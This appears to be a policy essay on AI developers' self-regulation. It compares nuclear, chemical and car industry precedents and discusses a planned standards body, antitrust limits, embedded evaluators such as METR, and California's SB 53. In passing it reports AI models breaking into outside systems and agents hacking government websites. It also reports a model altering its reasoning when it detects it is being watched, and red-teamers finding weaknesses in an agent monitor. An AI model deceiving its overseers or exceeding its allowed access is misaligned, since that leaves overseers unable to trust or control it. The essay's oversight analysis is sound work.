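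Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), traced the cooperation among US nuclear plant operators to their belief that another accident anywhere could close every plant. Under federal law, a major accident at one plant can also oblige the owners of all the others to contribute more than $150 million per reactor. The operators' mutual insurer requires membership in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and charges less for plants with good INPO grades.

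Peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner a scathing report, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had more effect once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

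Unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The regulator tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO was not responsible for the whole decline. INPO and the regulator also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining.

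INPO made plants safer without telling the public much. Campaigners sued to see reports it had given the regulator, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the reports could stay secret. People living near a reactor depend instead on the regulator, which keeps its own inspectors at every plant and publishes operators' reports of significant events.

AI developers would find INPO harder to copy than its record suggests. In 1979 most nuclear operators had regional monopolies, so a company could help another improve without losing customers.

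### Chemical companies and carmakers

Chemical companies also feared for their collective reputation after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Four years later, the industry's American trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours. Members reported their own progress to the association, which did not expel those that fell behind.

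Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions figures that American factories must publish by law. From 1987 to 1996, members improved no faster than other chemical companies, and some tests suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that such programmes are hard to sustain without penalties, because poor performers can join for the reputation and change little. Anyone could look up a member's emissions, but companies didn't lose their membership over bad figures.

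Responsible Care did better on accidents than on emissions. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated in 2013 that it cut accidents at members' plants by about two thirds. One plausible reason is that an explosion is expensive for the company and obvious to outsiders, whereas few people notice when emissions fall more slowly than they could.

The European Commission found in 2021 that the German carmakers BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had avoided competing to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by spraying in a fluid called AdBlue. A bigger AdBlue tank allows more cleaning between refills but takes up space. From 2009 to 2014 the companies' engineers met regularly and agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should go between refills.

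The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also told the companies that some of their cooperation was legal, including a common design for the AdBlue filler neck. The meetings must have looked much like ordinary work on standards, and buyers had no way to know that their cars could have been cleaner. The agreement came to light because the law rewards the first member to confess.

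### What AI developers have agreed so far

AI developers have one established joint body and the White House accord, and they are planning a second joint body. The memberships of the three only partly overlap.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Planning the new standards body | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
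| Meta | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not reported | No |
| xAI | No | Not reported | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Not reported | Yes |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and dangerous new capabilities. If this works, a developer learns of a jailbreak from a competitor before criminals use it. But the members share this information with each other rather than the public, and the forum doesn't grade its members as INPO grades nuclear plants. It also has no start-up members, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

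The forum has been cautious even where its members' interests agree. They all lose when a Chinese company trains a cheaper model on their models' answers. Yet the forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that because of antitrust law, members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to discussing how to detect such copying and had not discussed how to counter it. If antitrust law makes the companies this cautious when cooperation would save them money, the companies are unlikely to be more open about their own faults.

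The original proposal was for a stronger body than the one now planned. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokers, can fine or ban them, and answers to a government regulator.

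Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing an AI safety watchdog before Dario Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. They wanted federal oversight, but the White House told them to find a consensus within the industry first. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* describes how they then went ahead without the government. They hope to launch the watchdog, called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027.

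SAFA would write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and define what companies' voluntary promises mean in practice. Common reporting rules could help a lot, since nobody can yet compare OpenAI's incident count with Anthropic's. The planners disagree about whether SAFA should also test models. None of its reported tasks includes punishing members, so it would resemble FINRA much less than its founders first intended.

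The White House accord is even weaker. Its four layers are the internal controls, outside auditor and board committee described earlier, plus an internal team that checks whether the controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The controls should also keep models from breaking into other systems.

These are sensible steps, and the outside check would be a real change at a company that had none. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord prescribes no common testing method, as Business Standard points out. The reports go to the company's own board. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, but not to publish results or inspect one another, and a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. As Gan noted, the accord also lets each company set its own speed.

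Basu reported that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as a finished job. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump has also said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and gave it no powers.

### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

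American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, and weigh most others by their effect on competition. Safety is a poor defence. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

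Telling a competitor about a jailbreak doesn't restrict anyone's output, so it is probably already legal. An agreement to delay new models is much legally riskier because, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains, it can look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

A bill now before Congress would protect both. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks introduced on 23 July, companies could share information and help each other with six kinds of risk:

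- theft, copying or use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in ways that threaten national security
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or shut it down
- AI that improves itself in a way that could cause any of these
- weak security that could let an outsider cause them

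Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, release or testing of AI if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. They would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and for almost no other purpose. The department could still ask a judge to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall.

The bill's section on joint delays has some weaknesses. Companies would have to notify the department but wouldn't have to wait for an answer. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers might never learn that the developers had agreed to hold something back. The bill's explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing up markets applies only to its section on sharing information, though companies that fixed prices would struggle to prove they were acting only for safety. An agreement to limit testing could also qualify. That makes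 sense for hacking tests that might spill onto the internet, but it could also protect companies that agree to look less hard for faults.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the defence bill still contains that exemption. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Congress was still working on the defence bill at the start of December, and that Democrats will control both chambers in January.

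Few antitrust specialists want an exemption for AI safety work. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, though many wanted the agencies to explain what companies may do.

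The developers disagree about whether they need a waiver to discuss safety with each other. Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its talks with Anthropic and Google didn't need one, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

The best argument for a law is that official guidance can't prevent private lawsuits. Just Security, whose contributors advised the bill's sponsors, made this argument, and events soon supported it. On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. The suit relies heavily on Amodei's essay and the other leaders' public support for it, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says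 Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Public support for an idea is weak evidence of a deal, but the suit still gives lawyers at OpenAI and Google a reason to advise against copying Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, even if each company would make that decision alone.

Antitrust law is a much weaker excuse for silence about faults. It restricts what competitors do together, so it doesn't prevent a developer from publishing results from tests of its own models or a rival's. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption.

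### The charge that it would be a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest competitors writing them.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the charge in more detail. Frontier developers, it argues, lose huge sums because each must keep up with the others. If they all slowed down, they could spend less without fear of being overtaken, and the cost of complying with new rules would keep newcomers out. The article also compares Amodei's wish for companies to verify each other's safety commitments with the published freight rates that railway cartels once lobbied for, which helped them catch members who offered secret discounts.

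Sharing information can help competitors collude. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete makers charged, hoping to help buyers. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard reported in 1997 that prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. This was probably because the companies could now see who was undercutting them. AI developers could likewise use shared release dates and training plans to limit competition, but descriptions of jailbreaks would be of little use for that.

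The financial motive for slowing down is weaker than the magazine suggests, because Anthropic must pay for much of the computing capacity it has ordered even if it uses less. A slowdown could also both help the companies' profits and make people safer, so the profit doesn't prove that the danger is a pretext. In Levin and colleagues' model, which ignores harm to outsiders, a cartel even discloses more than competing firms do.

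The cartel charge is therefore weak when developers share information about threats, and considerably stronger when they agree to delays that the public can't see. The German carmakers also met to discuss a technical problem, and the public learned of their agreement years after it began. Developers could answer much of the charge by publishing what they have agreed to delay, for how long, and what safety work they must finish before they resume. They could still keep the details of the danger secret.

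### Whether a dominant member would steady such a body

A very valuable company has more reason than its competitors to pay for a joint safety body. Suppose the body lowers the yearly chance of an industry-wide scare by one percentage point, and a scare takes 10% off every developer's value. The body is then worth $2 billion a year to a developer worth $2 trillion, but only $100 million to one worth $100 billion. If it costs $1 billion a year, the larger company would gain even by paying the whole bill, while at least ten of the smaller ones would have to share it just to break even. The economist Mancur Olson made this general argument in 1965, adding that small members tend to leave the cost to the large ones.

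But a company that pays most of the bill can also influence the rules. In the 1960s McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for devices that shut off a boiler when its water runs low. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, introduced a different design and in 1971 won over an important customer. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the engineering society committee that interpreted the boiler safety code. He helped draft a question to the committee, and its chairman replied with a letter suggesting that designs like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the letter to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, but by then Hydrolevel had gone out of business.

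A dominant AI developer wouldn't need to cheat so openly. If SAFA required an audit costing $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a developer with $1 billion in revenue would spend 5%. The rule might still be worth having, but Anthropic would have less reason than its smaller rivals to look for a cheaper version. SAFA would also decide who qualifies as an auditor, so its largest members could exclude the assessors who were hardest on them. Because Google owns part of Anthropic, two of the three companies planning SAFA already share a financial interest.

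The leader could also weaken the body by threatening to leave. If dues followed revenue and Anthropic earned about 42% of the industry's total, as in the earlier example, its departure would remove the same share of the budget. The other members would be reluctant to punish it. INPO didn't depend so heavily on any one operator. An operator that left would also have had trouble with its insurer and still faced a regulator that could close its plants.

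The law and FINRA's own rules limit these dangers at FINRA. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, a government commission approves its rules, and people from outside the industry hold most of its board seats. If SAFA had compulsory membership and outside control, a dominant developer's money could make it more stable without letting that developer choose its own tests. Under the current plan, SAFA would be voluntary and have no government oversight, so its largest members could leave after an unfavorable test result.

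## Judging and checking a competitor's safety claims

SAFA doesn't exist yet, so customers and governments have to judge a developer's warnings for themselves. A developer that calls its rivals' models dangerous, or asks for stricter rules for everyone, may be right about the danger and may also expect to profit from saying so.

### How a warning can pay

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a change that raises its own costs, as long as the change raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose a new safety rule costs every developer $100 million a year. That is $1 per customer for a leader with 100 million customers and $10 per customer for a rival with 10 million. If the rivals raise their prices by $10 and the leader can then raise its own by $4 without losing customers, the leader earns an extra $300 million a year after paying for the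 rule. The leader could also weaken its rivals by cutting prices, but it would lose money immediately and might never get it back.

In the same year, Bruce Yandle, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, described the odd alliances behind such rules. Baptists argued publicly for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they made more money when legal shops had to close. An AI developer can be like both groups at once, sincerely afraid of the technology and well placed to profit from a rule against it.

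Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, sees mostly commercial self-interest in the leading developers' safety claims. He told the Associated Press that they were courting investors before going public and building "a wall or a moat" with safety as the reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that it was "very suspicious timing" to ask for slower development just as Chinese models were undercutting American ones on price. Many of those Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. A September report from Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were a little over four months behind the best closed American ones.

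Loke also thinks the companies' fears are real. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute agrees, but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". In response to the general charge, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused some training.

Timing is weak evidence against Anthropic, which published its first safety policy in 2023, long before it had shares to sell. The companies' requests are more revealing. Conrad Stosz used to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that already tests some frontier models. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the developers wanted to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, and weren't asking for more oversight from the agency.

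### Why a self-interested claim can still be true

Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous fault. A neutral tester would report the fault 90% of the time if it existed, and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time if it didn't. A report from that tester would raise the outsiders' estimate to 79%. A competitor that gains from the accusation might report real faults just as often but raise a false alarm 60% of the time, so its report would raise the estimate only to 39%.

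A competitor's motive makes its accusation weaker evidence, but the accusation is still evidence if the competitor is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. The small cigarette makers that frightened smokers in 1953 wanted their rivals' customers, but smoking did cause cancer.

Asking whether others can check a safety claim is more useful than guessing at the developer's motives. If a developer publishes a test that others can repeat, its reasons for publishing hardly matter. Dario Amodei's September warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet is much harder to use, because no one will be able to check it until it is too late to act on it.

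Whether a claim helps or hurts the company making it also affects how much trust it deserves. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that bad outcomes on one of its internal tests had fallen to 3.4%, from 18.8% with the previous model. It also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, because the model had begun to detect when testers were watching and change its explanations to suit them, according to Tom's Hardware. Outsiders can't easily check either statement, but the second deserves more trust because it makes the product less attractive.

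A safety warning is a sacrifice only if the company loses more from it than it gains. One that loses $1 billion in sales but adds $5 billion to the proceeds of a share sale leaves the company better off. It's unclear whether some of the examples that Amodei gave Nathan Calvin, published by thezvi, were sacrifices in this sense. Anthropic's support for restricting chip exports to China has caused trouble with partners it depends on, but the restrictions also hold back the Chinese developers that undercut it. Its strict biology filters are better evidence of sincerity, because they send customers to competitors.

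A safety claim is also more credible if the developer making it accepts the same consequences for itself. In June Amodei argued that the government should have the power to block model releases, including Anthropic's. But Calvin complained that a draft bill Anthropic later gave to Congress would have overridden much of state AI law and set a very high bar for the federal government to stop a release. He also objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that break-ins by its own models were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Amodei, however, had treated OpenAI's break-in as a reason for alarm about AI in general. The incidents did differ, but Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled both the letter and the bill better.

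A safety rule that applies to every developer can still favor some of them. Suppose a law required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release. Anthropic and OpenAI could comply easily because their models run on computers they control, but a developer that publishes its model's weights could never comply. There is a good safety argument for such a law, since people remove the refusal training from downloaded models and share the results, but the law would also eliminate the leaders' cheapest competitors.

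### Letting outsiders in

Most serious claims about safety concern things that only the developer can see, so checking them requires access inside the company. An embedded evaluator can watch a model develop, read test records and question staff. Earlier outside testers mostly got a finished model and a few weeks to test it.

Preparing to show records to an outsider can improve a company's own search. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set of test runs that the company's July search for break-ins had missed. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

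On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the details of how the models are built. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access.

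| Level | What evaluators see | What they may publish | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for one narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, for biological and chemical weapons |
| Middle | More internal information | Anything, after limited redactions they can dispute in public | Nobody named in October |
| Highest | Roughly what an employee sees | The same as the middle level | METR |

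The right to publish was the hardest part to negotiate. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could say, because they feared losing trade secrets. METR had worked under such terms in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary (METR, 2026).

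Companies have some reason to be careful about giving evaluators access, because each evaluator is another organisation that a thief can attack. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

OpenAI was slower than Anthropic to let outsiders in. In October it allowed one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, to spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors its internal agents, and they found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors go further, so both companies had evaluators inside by December. However, METR's published terms at Anthropic were the strongest.

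### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two expect to spend at least $1 billion each over five years on this kind of work. Anthropic admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic also says pooled or government money would be better than its own. Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so it has both a fee and a business relationship to protect.

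METR takes no payment from developers. It is funded by donations and recently raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But developers give it free use of their models, which it relies on for research and evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators working inside Anthropic can be free of financial influence. He notes that Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic, and an evaluator who hopes to be hired may soften a report. If they earn the same, someone with a stake in the company is probably paying them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron. Amodei compared it to the supervisors who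 work inside large banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit them because the law requires it.

Other critics object to METR's personal ties to Anthropic. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) points out that METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, who once shared a house with Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. These ties are real and could make METR's staff more willing to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt, although the article is a partisan attack and its talk of a "globalist movement" explains nothing. The blogger SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, makes the more serious complaint that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can end METR's access at will.

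Even if every evaluator is honest, some are stricter than others, and a company that picks its own can pick the most lenient. Anthropic hasn't approached only friendly organizations, however. In October it was also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose co-founder Thomas Wolf signed the statement against Anthropic a month later.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR's published work is the best evidence about its independence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of dangerously speeding up AI research, and found that the company's report didn't adequately support the conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

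Its October review dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had argued that the company's models probably couldn't do much serious harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop many of the remaining dangers. Anthropic called its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work in the worst case, where a model had harmful aims in everything it did.

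In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, not because they trusted Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

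The reason for the agreement matters because limited capability is the one protection that every new model weakens. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that can cause one, has harmful aims, and gets past the safeguards, with chances of 1%, 10% and 50% respectively. The overall risk is 0.05%. If the next model is much more capable and the 1% becomes 50%, the risk rises to 2.5%, even though its aims and the safeguards are no worse.

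The October review had its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. It did neither, and they say they changed no conclusions at its request.

METR had much more access for a second review, which it published on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. It spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI's help. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold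 for automated research, which was awkward because the company's chief executive had just called for slower development.

Anthropic redacted a lot of that work. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's findings harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons may be true, but readers can't tell which redactions protect the public and which protect the company. They do at least know that important findings are missing, because METR could say openly that Anthropic had removed some of those that most influenced its view of the risk, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

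METR has rejected an argument, questioned a method and reported an unwelcome finding just before a record share sale, so it is hard to call it a rubber stamp. These reviews don't show how the embedded team will behave, since Anthropic arranged them separately. Personal ties should also worry readers more when METR makes a judgement than when it reports a measurement. A colleague can check a measured rate of progress, but sympathy for a company could affect a judgement such as "the risk is low" without anyone noticing.

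### When the law makes silence expensive

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety, found in February that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were turning parts of it into law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American example. It applies most strictly to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must:

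- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model
- tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger
- regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally

The law also bans seriously misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report on internal models is valuable because competitors can't test those models.

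But SB 53 has large gaps. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer also counts, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe more likely. Most of the 2026 break-ins may therefore not have counted as critical incidents. Incident reports to the state are confidential, and the public gets only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earns in eight minutes.

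The European Union's AI Act carries bigger penalties, up to about $2 billion for Anthropic. It requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself or through experts, and take a model off the European market.

The power to inspect probably matters more than the fine. In the earlier example, a developer worth $1 trillion hid a fault that had a 30% chance of coming out, and would have disclosed it if that chance had been above 36.4%. Adding $2 billion to the penalty would lower this threshold only to 35.7%, so the developer would still hide the fault. An inspector who raised the chance of exposure to 40% would make the developer disclose it.

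Employees can also raise it. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms required departing staff to stay silent and let the company take back their stock options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. SB 53 now bans retaliation against staff who work on serious risks and report a danger to the authorities or to a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. The law doesn't protect other staff, contractors, or someone who goes to a newspaper. European whistle-blower rules are broader and have covered breaches of the AI Act since August, but most frontier researchers work in the United States.

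Several people have spoken out anyway. thezvi recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned this autumn and said publicly that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Such resignations reveal a good deal about how staff see their employer, but seldom a particular fault that someone could fix.

### If every developer preferred silence

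If all the frontier developers decided they were better off saying nothing about faults, criticism from rivals and voluntary reports would stop, and embedded evaluators might not last much longer. If Anthropic alone expelled METR, the expulsion would be a public warning and worried customers could switch to another developer, but they would have no better alternative if every developer expelled its evaluators in the same month. Amodei proposed in November that the law should require embedded evaluators. This would remove the weakness if companies couldn't choose or dismiss the evaluators.

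SB 53 would still require incident reports, but the state relies on developers to send them. If a developer broke the law by hiding an incident, someone would have to discover it before the state could act.

Whistle-blowers can report a fault even if the companies don't want them to. If 50 people know of a fault and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in time, the chance that at least one will is about 40%. If better protection raises each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 64%. Real colleagues aren't independent, because they share the same fears and may each wait for someone else to speak, but a small increase in each person's willingness to report can still make a fault much harder to hide.

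Outsiders who find the damage themselves can also make it public. Transluce, an evaluation lab that has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, published findings in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. Victims can report an intrusion too if they notice it, but the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed.

None of these people can reveal a fault that nobody has found, and developers that wanted faults kept quiet would have good reason to test less. The European Commission could find some of those faults by running its own tests, but its powers mainly cover models on the European market. For a model that a developer keeps internal, California gets only the developer's own summary.
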